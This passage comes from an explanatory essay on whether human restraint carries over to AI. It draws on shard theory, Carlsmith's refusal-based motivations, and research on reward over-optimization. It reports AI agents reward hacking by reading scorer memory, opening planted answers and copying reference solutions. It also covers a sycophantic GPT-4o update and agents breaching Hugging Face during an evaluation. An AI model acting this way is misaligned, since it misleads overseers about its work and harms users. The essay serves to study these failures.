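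This weakens peaceful human coexistence as evidence about values, because people coexist under limits that greater capability might remove. It also shifts part of the AI problem from getting values exactly right to preventing any one agent from gaining unchecked control. Carlsmith doesn't think the shift solves the problem. A world with many competing AI systems could still go badly if none of them cared about people and people had nothing to bargain with.

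A commenter on the essay disputes the broader claim that adding powerful agents with different values makes one's own life worse. The commenter argues that this would make population growth bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer has different values and reduces everybody else's share of power. The commenter doubts that a person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks different values are dangerous in themselves. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who expects AI systems to be far stronger than people, whereas human newcomers are about as strong as everyone else and need other people.

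### Nobody has been both the firm and the eater

The fourth step, that greater capability removes the limits, has the least support from human evidence. Over the past 100,000 years, people's options have changed enormously while individual brains have changed very little. The human record therefore shows what happens when agents of roughly constant ability get more options, but not what happens when the agents themselves become much more able.

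Soares says that "we" invented fast food, but firms invented the cookies that other people overeat. Those people still have the ordinary human limits of fullness, boredom and competing wants. A highly capable AI system could both design the thing it wants most and consume it. The patients with electrodes in their brains came closer to this than most people, but they still depended on a surgeon and a stimulator that somebody else had built.

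Absolute rulers are another partial test, because they could order other people to search on their behalf. A French visitor credited Moulay Ismail, the sultan of Morocco around 1700, with more than a thousand children, and in 2014 Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer calculated that this number was biologically possible. If the report is true, at least one man pushed his sex drive much further when the usual limits disappeared. But he is a single case, and historians remember extreme rulers better than moderate ones. His extreme behavior also still served the drive's original function. He had no supernormal substitute for sex and presumably little reason to use contraception, so he left far more descendants than a moderate man would have.

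## The argument that capable agents need not seek extremes

The claim that greater capability removes human limits assumes that an agent compares its options and picks whichever scores highest on its proxy values. Quintin Pope, who denied that liking ice cream was a failure of training, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, think people don't choose this way and that AI systems needn't either. They helped develop shard theory, an account of motivation in which a value influences decisions only in situations that trigger it. For example, concern for a friend affects what someone does when the friend needs help but has little effect on which sandwich they buy.

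### Wanting something and wanting a high score for it

Turner explains the difference with the example of a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cared about her judgement, an essay that only looked like hard work would fully satisfy him, so he would have a reason to study her blind spots. He would gain nothing from such an essay if he cared about the work itself.

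Turner thinks caring about her judgement is very different from caring about the work, even though the boy would behave the same on most school days either way. Turner imagines one person who loves pink diamonds and another who loves white ones. If either became superintelligent, they would make a lot of diamonds. But a system that wants plans a wise judge would rate as good ways to make diamonds might make none, since the surest way to get a top rating may be to write a plan whose wording misleads the judge. The system wouldn't need to tamper with anyone to do this, and the judge could even be imaginary.

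In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading (a judge that no plan can fool) unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train a judge secure against a system as intelligent as itself.

Turner objects to systems that want high scores, but developers could still score a system's behaviour during training. He argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A child who picks up a lollipop and enjoys it was thinking about the lollipop, so the child learns to want lollipops rather than activity in a reward circuit.

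Friendship works in a similar way. Suppose Anna's friend Ben is in hospital. Her sense of friendship responds to cues such as a warm voice, shared jokes and someone remembering what she said last week. The experience that triggers it most strongly might be taking a drug that makes strangers feel like old friends, or hiring an actor to find her fascinating. Anna would seriously consider both if she were searching for the strongest trigger, but she thinks about Ben instead. Perhaps four ideas come to mind, such as visiting him or sending a book, and she picks the visit because it seems best. Her sense of friendship helps her judge these ideas, but they came to mind because they concern Ben. If somebody suggests the actor, she says no, because hiring him does nothing for Ben.

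Anna compares very few plans, so she is unlikely to run into one that looks much better than it is. In the earlier example, where one option in 10,000 is a trap, a set of four would include one 0.04% of the time. Her thinking also doesn't steer her toward such plans. A capable AI system might consider millions of plans. If it kept whichever scored highest, it would pick a trap even without aiming at one, so it would have to narrow its search as Anna does.

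Turner accepts that this protection fails when somebody else does the searching. A boy who really values hard work can still be fooled by an adversary who controls what he sees. Customers are in roughly this position when a firm tests thousands of recipes on them, so the distinction applies to an agent's own search and we can infer little from it about outside optimizers.

### Flawed judgement and flawed concepts

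Critics reply that many AI designs unintentionally contain such a search. In one common design for systems that learn by trial and error, one network predicts the results of actions, another proposes actions, and a third estimates how good each result would be. A planning procedure looks ahead and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are too high for some strange situations, the procedure tends to find those situations.

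Defenders answer that an agent able to choose what to think about wouldn't search every possible plan for the one it finds most convincing. Someone who knows they are easily persuaded wouldn't pay a consultant to write the most convincing plan possible, because being convinced isn't what they want. Turner adds that such a search wastes effort, since the agent has to protect its judgement against the plans it is trying to produce. Critics reply that an agent that could tell which plans to leave out would already have solved much of the problem.

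A different case is harder for Turner and Pope. Suppose an AI system learned to value diamonds from examples, and its concept of a diamond includes a cheap fake that never appeared in training. It might make enormous numbers of fakes without fooling itself, because by its own values they count as diamonds. Defenders say the system has no particular reason to think of fakes, since thinking about geology and real diamonds is what worked in the past. That is plausible while the fakes are obscure, but once technology makes them an obvious, cheap option, ordinary planning would find them too. Similarly, the people who first boiled cane juice down to sugar did so because they wanted something sweet, not because they were looking for a flaw in their sense of taste.

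So the distinction is a better answer to the worry that an agent will seek out errors in its own judgement than to the worry that its values are slightly wrong. Slightly wrong values may not matter if the error is like preferring pink diamonds to white ones, but they matter a lot if it is like valuing fake diamonds that lack whatever made diamonds worth having.

### Staying away from known temptations

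Some people avoid temptations they expect to enjoy, which is odd behaviour for an agent that maximizes pleasure. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems that learn like brains might acquire motives, calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", where exploration is the machine-learning term for trying new actions to see what they bring. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he says he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who wants to smoke. Turner has a similar example, of a kind man who turns abusive whenever he enters one particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house, so his values don't have to be good in every situation for him to behave well.

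Byrnes explains the mechanism by separating learning that improves a person's understanding of the world from learning that changes what they want in response to reward. Reading about nicotine changes only their understanding. They therefore decide whether to try a cigarette based on the desires they had before smoking, which can include a strong wish to stay healthy. After a few weeks of smoking, they would be deciding based on different desires. This fits the soldiers in Vietnam, who showed restraint mainly by never starting.

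One critic who debated this with Byrnes thinks our reluctance to take cocaine has another source. If an agent is rewarded when somebody presses a button, a simple version might be content with videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the real button, and a still cleverer one would notice the wire behind it and want to trigger the reward directly. People mostly stop at the equivalent of the real button, and the critic suspects that evolution, rather than learning within a lifetime, made them care about real things at that level. If so, an AI system that learned only from its own rewards would drift towards wireheading. Byrnes answers that an agent that already loves the button would hate to short the wire, because that would destroy the thing it loves and change its desires.

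The human evidence doesn't settle this. Refined cocaine is too new for evolution to have selected against it specifically, but evolution could have given people a general concern for their health and for each other. The veterans learned during their lives about the dangers that put them off heroin, wherever their wish to avoid those dangers came from. Culture probably contributes too. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, noting that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day.

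AI systems may also differ from humans in how accurately they learn from reward. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepts that a human brain might credit a reward only to the thoughts nearest to it, but guesses that advanced AI systems would trace it back to the broader goal that produced the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day on a drug brings 10 units of pleasure and a day with friends brings 6. A brain that credits the drug strategy with only three in ten of its rewards learns to value it at 3 on average, and prefers the friends. A system that assigned credit perfectly would learn to value the drug at 10 and the friends at 6, and would prefer the drug if it ever tried it.

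Whether an AI system avoids a loophole in its reward, as people might avoid heroin, depends on timing. People hear about addiction before anyone offers them heroin. A system in training takes a huge number of actions, many of them before it understands its own situation, and training rewards any that score well. By the time the system could decide to avoid a loophole, it may already have learned to like exploiting it.

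### When training fits its measure too closely

Byrnes expects the learning process that gives an agent good desires to corrupt them if it continues long enough. Each round of learning brings the desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the desire that fits best is for approval by any means, and he imagines a system that kidnaps people's families to get it. With enough training on his mother's reactions, Turner's boy who values hard work could therefore become the boy who values her judgement.

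Most people keep learning all their lives without ending up this way, and Byrnes proposes a partial explanation in the case of compassion. He thinks the brain adjusts its model of what hurts or pleases people mainly when somebody is physically present. When nobody is there, the model keeps producing feelings but stops changing. Someone who cheats an absent friend and gets away with it therefore still feels bad, and doesn't gradually learn that it's fine. An AI system whose reward depends only on visible behaviour lacks this protection, because every undetected violation teaches it that violations are rewarded. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified, and it is still a hypothesis about the brain.

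Developers could likewise halt changes to a system's desires at a chosen point, but Byrnes sees dangers in this too. The system would apply a vague concept such as "human flourishing" to situations the concept was never made for. When people face a new moral question, they can consult their own feelings again, but a system without such feelings may extend the concept in ways people would find absurd. A commenter on the essay is more hopeful, because current language models already reason fairly well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes doesn't offer a way to choose the stopping point.

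### Buyers and difficult goals

Grace argues that customers for AI systems also have reasons to avoid anything close to a maximizer. She uses the term pseudo-agent for a system that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximizing anything. Every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some extent, because true maximization takes too much computation. A thermostat is far from a maximizer, while a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and eventually running a mining empire is much closer to one.

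Grace thinks a lot of useful work needs only what she calls weak pseudo-agents. Her example is a machine made of a vast number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to tidy, and it would not tend to turn itself into a better maximizer.

Grace argues that if hard optimization for slightly wrong goals does great damage, as pessimists claim, then mild cases of it should visibly harm the first customers, who will want less of it. Employers, too, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on a level of agency that gives buyers most of what they want without intolerable side effects. She adds that this level would probably be higher than is best for society, because some side effects fall on people who aren't the buyers.

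Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace in 2022, agree that a system could drive a car this way. But they think the argument fails for goals that nobody can currently achieve, such as preventing all disease. A system that reliably achieves such a goal must, almost by definition, use methods that people haven't found, and they expect most of those methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes goals harder. For example, it is more difficult to place advertisements well enough to win an election when the other party has an equally good system.

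Jenner and Treutlein also doubt that buyers will always see the damage in time. Methods for controlling AI might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, or people might slowly lose control without noticing. They treat this as an open question on which much of the disagreement depends.

Their argument about difficult goals conflates how novel a search's results are with how dangerous its options are. A chess program finds moves that no person has thought of, but it can only move pieces. A system that searches only among molecules can likewise discover a surprising drug but can't manipulate a regulator. Novelty becomes dangerous when the options include dangerous acts. Preventing all disease would probably require running trials, raising money and persuading governments, so the argument applies much better to that goal than to finding one new antibiotic. How far Grace's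 buyers protect us depends on how much of what they want can come from systems with narrow options.

### Refusing actions instead of choosing outcomes

A system with broad options might still be safe if it refuses to use the dangerous ones. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument. He also accepts that any long-term goals AI systems acquire through current training methods would probably contain enough error for it to apply. But he argues that a system's favourite future need not be one we would be happy to live in, as long as the system follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

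Refusing in this sense is about actions, not outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying asks whether what they are about to say is a lie. They don't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number they will tell in their own lifetime. They might refuse to lie today even if this meant telling five lies next year. An AI system could treat its instructions in the same way. If told to pursue a distant goal, it would do so to follow the instruction, not because it wanted the goal for its own sake.

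Carlsmith thinks such motivations tolerate more error. His example is an image classifier, which can recognize most photographs of cats even though it processes them differently from a person and makes some mistakes that no person would. Small errors in its concept of a cat would matter much more in a search for the most cat-like image possible, as in the search for the most face-like one. He thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognizing cats than searching for the most cat-like image.

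He also imagines a system that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. People's concepts of honesty also differ slightly, and we still trust many people in unfamiliar situations. Even if the system looked for the most schmonest action, that action would not obviously be to take over the world. A preference about the long-term future, by contrast, almost always gives an agent a reason to want power.

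Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to want power because a complicated mixture of preferences will probably include at least one that can never be fully satisfied. Carlsmith thinks this shows only that a system would see some benefit in seizing power. Its choice also depends on how content it is without power, how strongly it objects to the actions required, and how much it fears failing. Similarly, many people want unlimited money, but few rob banks. The possible benefit would settle the choice only if taking over had almost no downside, and Carlsmith sees no reason to assume that for systems of intermediate ability.

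### When refusals have gaps

Carlsmith concedes a well-known problem with this approach, called the "nearest unblocked strategy" or "nearest unblocked neighbor". If a system is pursuing a difficult goal and refuses to lie, it may find a plan that works just as well without quite lying, such as making true but misleading statements. People do the same with tax law. Even a system with perfectly human scruples could look for power that its scruples permit, so the problem doesn't require alien motives.

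It also weakens the comparison with recognizing cats, since nobody takes photographs in order to slip past the classifier. A planner that keeps the most effective plan its refusals allow does something close to that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals block each way of seizing power with 99% reliability, that the failures are independent, and that any way of seizing power would serve the system's goal better than every harmless plan:

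| Ways of seizing power that would work | Chance that refusals miss at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The lower rows are too pessimistic because they treat refusals as independent, while a system that objects to one way of deceiving people probably objects to many others for the same reason. The table still shows that refusals adequate for a few dangerous routes are nearly useless when there are a thousand, which is why Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict what systems can do.

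The strength of a system's refusals also matters. If its objection to lying, for example, has a finite weight, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. If the weight is infinite, the system might say almost nothing, because nearly every sentence has some tiny chance of being false. Carlsmith prefers a finite weight, which developers would have to set by trading off these two failures.

A commenter on his essay doubts that training would produce refusals like ours at all. The commenter thinks people follow norms largely because they want to approve of themselves, so their most careful planning supports the norm. Training on difficult tasks would instead teach an AI system to plan for results, with refusals added on top. The system would then treat an operator's request to stop as another obstacle.

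Carlsmith replies to the general worry by pointing to how well current systems behave in situations outside their training, although test results are mixed. Still, he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange, poorly understood motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes developers can use less powerful systems to find a better method.

### What planning like ours would require

For human restraint to carry over, an AI system would have to share several features of human planning that don't follow from intelligence:

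- It would consider plans because of what they do for the things it values, and would not generate millions of plans and keep the top scorer.
- It would understand a temptation before training had rewarded it for giving in.
- Its desires would stop changing, at least in some respects, before they matched the flaws in its developers' measure.
- Its refusals would cover nearly all the harmful routes open to it, or somebody else would have closed the rest.

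People consider few plans partly because thinking is slow and tiring. An AI system that considered few plans only because computing was expensive would consider more as computing got cheaper, just as Simon's house seller held out for a higher price when waiting cost less. If a system instead avoids searching for plans that would deceive it because it doesn't want to be deceived, that reason remains however much computing power it gets.

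An agent that can modify itself could preserve its restraint or remove it. Byrnes argues that agents with long-term aims will by default resist changes to their desires. Someone leading a long campaign against nuclear weapons would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. By the same reasoning, a system whose desires can be fully satisfied has no motive to make them insatiable. But this resistance would also protect bad desires from correction, and it isn't absolute, since people often welcome the changes that come with age.

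A system's refusals may be less likely than its aims to survive self-modification. A system that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want the same, but one that merely refuses to kill could build a successor without that refusal and not break its own rule. One critic compares such a refusal to disgust at picking up insects, which most people are happy to leave to someone else. Byrnes answers that people also feel responsible for what they do indirectly, since a person who builds a robot to murder a friend has plainly been a bad friend. A system's refusals would need to include the same idea of responsibility.

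Some people also expect that a self-editing system will become more consistent, and so more like a maximizer. Grace doubts that the result is predictable. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices that it treats oranges as better than pears in some choices and worse in others, it may decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still be circular.

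Competition is probably the greater threat. Turner disputes the view that a maximizer would beat a non-maximizer in a fair economic contest, arguing that the maximizer spends effort producing plans that exploit its own judgement and more effort defending against them. Carlsmith adds that energy and charm seem to matter far more for people's success than perfectly consistent preferences. He accepts, though, that a law-abiding system will earn less wherever a rival can break the law without getting caught. Byrnes thinks that AI systems limited to familiar behaviour would be unable to stop rogue systems that have no such limits.

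The human record is a poor guide to whether restraint lasts under this kind of competition, because people who stop eating when they are full don't lose business to people who keep eating. Food firms do compete, and a company that uses an AI system to win customers puts the system in the same position as those firms.

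## How current AI systems treat imperfect objectives

Current AI systems offer more direct evidence than human appetites do, because developers train them on measures known to be imperfect. Some systems have exploited flaws in these measures during training, and some trained systems have searched for loopholes in their tasks.

### Training against a reward model

Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements, usually about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is most reliable for answers like the ones people judged, and the chatbot's answers become less like those as training continues.

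Beyond some point, further training against a reward model raises the predicted score while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Checking real quality at every stage would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used one fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on data it had labelled, optimized answers against those models, and scored the results with the fixed one.

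They tracked how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard measure called KL divergence. Quality first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the formula they fitted for reinforcement learning is:

gain in quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The gain peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log *d* = α/β. So for any α and β, the answers are no better than the original model's once training has gone about 2.7 times as far as the peak, and they get worse beyond that. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 1.00 at *d* = 1, 1.36 at the peak, 0.62 at *d* = 6 and −0.89 at *d* = 9.

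Some newer methods train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for real quality. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality sometimes starts to decline before the model has gone through its training data once.

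### How much more data helps

More human judgements should make a reward model harder to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they then picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of as many as 8,192.

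The best achievable improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, 500 times as much data raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a model move away from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Their theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, and they have not yet tested the result on human judgements.

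Optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. If a reward model rates every answer 5 points too high, it still ranks the answers correctly, and picking the highest-rated one does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites research by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization finds, as in the earlier example with traps.

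### Three training runs that went wrong

Recent training runs show how much the size of the loss varies:

- **Medical and scientific answers.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models that trained on scores from a grading checklist. On an unfamiliar set of medical questions, true performance rose with the reward for about 240 steps and peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had slipped to roughly 28%, while the reward had climbed to 72%. In a science version, true performance fell 22 points from its peak.
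- **Searching for information.** The agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) earned points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for following the format, as well as for accuracy. Its reward stood at about 0.50 while its exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.
- **Legal reasoning.** In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a model's answers 86 words longer on average and fuller of citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

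The search agent's developers doubled its maximum response length, which did not help, and then attributed the problem to the way the reward added up separate points. As with the agent that maximizes 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*, the reward a model gets from a plain sum for each additional point does not shrink as it collects more, so it has no reason to stop collecting easy points.

In that sense these runs are cases of extreme pursuit. The pursuit came from the training process, though, and did not require any of the models to want anything. In each case, the developers could also fix the problem simply by checking performance on questions with known answers and returning to the version from before the decline. Neth's advice to optimize a proxy until things get worse works here because the developers can see when that happens.

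### Inputs that score better than good answers

The closest AI equivalent of Tinbergen's red rod is a text that a grader scores higher than any good answer. Researchers and developers have found several, mostly by accident. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention that Anthropic undid a training run after its agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

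A deliberate search can push a proxy much further. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question, with wording they had tuned to score highly with an automatic judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers, it won 86.5% of the time. The reply had none of the content of a good answer, just as the rod that gull chicks pecked at did not look like a gull.

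An outside optimizer, such as a researcher or a training process, can exploit these graders. The graders only score what they are given, so they provide little evidence about Turner and Pope's prediction that an agent need not look for ways to fool its own judgement.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly to users' momentary approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

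OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Competing rewards had evidently been limiting sycophancy, much as competing drives limit what people do, until OpenAI changed their relative strength.

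The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards called the launch "the wrong call". In its first post about the incident, which a user copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

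A thumbs-up records what someone wants in the moment. Like engagement with a ranked feed, the number of thumbs-ups can rise while the product serves people's considered preferences less well. The outcome was not extreme, though. Training had made the model's manner worse, but there is no sign that the model looked for new ways to win approval. People noticed the flattery within days because it was so obvious, and a smaller shift might have lasted much longer.

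Phan and colleagues found that nine recent agents still moved probability estimates towards what the user believed or stood to gain from. The agents scored between 9 and 35 on a scale where 100 is the largest possible shift.

### Agents that look for loopholes

An agent that writes software or does research can search for loopholes itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes one task in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote switched off a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time, then returned the correct answer, which it had found in the scoring software's memory.

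How often o3 reward hacked varied widely by task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because those tasks were harder.

In later tests, cheating also depended on both the opportunity to cheat and the difficulty of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that no agent cheated on a set of competition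 maths problems, but its automatic check flagged most runs on another benchmark.

In another test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Phan and colleagues built the broadest set of such temptations. Each of their tasks makes it clear that the agent should do its own work, and most also contain a clue that leads to the answer. For example, an agent that has to work out where a photograph was taken may find a note in the image file that points to the coordinates. Noticing the note doesn't count as cheating, but opening the file with the coordinates does. The table gives the results for five of the nine agents in four of the ten categories:

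| Agent | Mathematical research | Simple computation by hand | Office work for clients | Software repair | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 43% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 100% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

These figures probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to be tempting. Some of the prompts are also ambiguous. The prompt for the photograph task says the aim is to finish with the highest score possible, which an agent might take as permission to cheat. When Phan and colleagues reworded one sentence of a chess task to ask for a demonstration of "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply.

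A low cheating rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities a test offered. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, flagged no cheating in the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Its designers partly credit careful prompts and tasks that leave little room for cheating.

### Did the newest models stop cheating?

On one benchmark, the newest models cheated much less often than their immediate predecessors. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for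 GPT-6 Astra. The most common method was to look up the reference solution in the project's version history.

A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and these percentages exclude failed tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the two Fable models on the 36 tasks that both had passed. The older model had cheated on 67% of them and the newer one on 11%, so the exclusion of failed tasks does not explain most of the fall. However, the test conditions differed between models, and Luo and colleagues treat all the comparisons as descriptive.

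The software column in the table above shows nearly the same results, with 10% for Fable 5.1 and zero for Astra. But both models opened a planted proof in about nine out of ten mathematical tasks. Their developers seem to have dealt with a well-known form of cheating without removing the general tendency. Carlsmith's worry about refusals with gaps seems to apply here, since an agent that stops cheating in one way may still cheat in a similar way.

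METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A drop in detected cheating can therefore mean either that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR recommends closing the loopholes that a monitor finds instead of punishing the model for using them.

### Do instructions help?

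If an agent cheats because it misunderstands the task, clearer instructions should stop it. METR tested this with o3 by adding four different instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Separately telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

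Other tests found somewhat larger effects:

- A participant in a one-week project with BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated METR's finding on a similar task, where o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions changed nothing, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced it to 3 of 10.
- In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed the validity of the results lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points.
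- Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. This often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when they asked for its own work.

Simple changes that made Thaman's tasks harder to exploit worked better, cutting cheating by 88% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for much of this behaviour. After o3 planned to cheat in the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Phan and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 5 had failed an automatic check seven times while designing a protein. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

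### Shortcuts or a drive for high scores?

Most of this cheating looks like opportunistic shortcuts. The agent has a finite task, finds an available answer, uses it and stops. In several of the tests, agents also cheated more when honest work was harder, which fits an agent that takes the easiest route to an acceptable result. But an agent that maximizes its score would behave in much the same way, because it gains nothing by cheating on a task it can complete honestly.

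METR notes that its tests give the models no reward. It infers that the models learned during training that such tricks earn reward, and that they carry the habit into similar situations. Such a habit can do serious harm even if a model has no aim beyond the task. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

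People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring high, but METR knows of only one case in which any of them exploited the scoring as the models did. A few cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late. The comparison suggests that people's honesty depends on more than understanding what someone else wants, since the models seem to understand that too.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The result depended on how it counted those attempts:

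| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry more that they had learned to avoid detection.

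### Can a language model tell when it has enough?

A task tests restraint more directly when it has a target level and going past it makes the result worse. Human appetite works somewhat like this. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple 100-step simulations. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. It received a small reward for each unit it added and a large penalty if the level strayed more than 10 from its target.

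When they had one level to manage, both models mostly kept it near the target. With two independent levels, they often began well but then let one grow far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held the first level within a few units of its target but kept adding more and more to the second. At step 99 it added 325 units, although the second level was already more than 10,000 above its target of 100. Under the simulation's rules, that step brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000.

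In another simulation, the models allocated up to 10 units per step between two goods with diminishing returns on each, so the best policy was to keep the two in balance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one good from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. In another run, where the prompt stated that balance was necessary, it finished with 659 and 571. GPT-4o mini received the same hint in one run but finished with 125 and 1,105.

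The model saw the penalties after every step, and a system that maximized its total reward would have stayed near the target, so these extreme outcomes are not evidence of an agent that pursues its reward too hard. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own previous moves or falling back on an assumption that more is always better, but they don't claim to know which.

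They also suggest that training on rewards with diminishing returns might prevent the problem, which would give language models something like satiation. They ran each simulation only ten times per model and did not report how often each failure occurred. Developers have released far more capable models since. Several failures began only after dozens of sensible steps. In one run of the two-level simulation, GPT-4o mini behaved well until step 42, so a 40-step test would have missed the failure.
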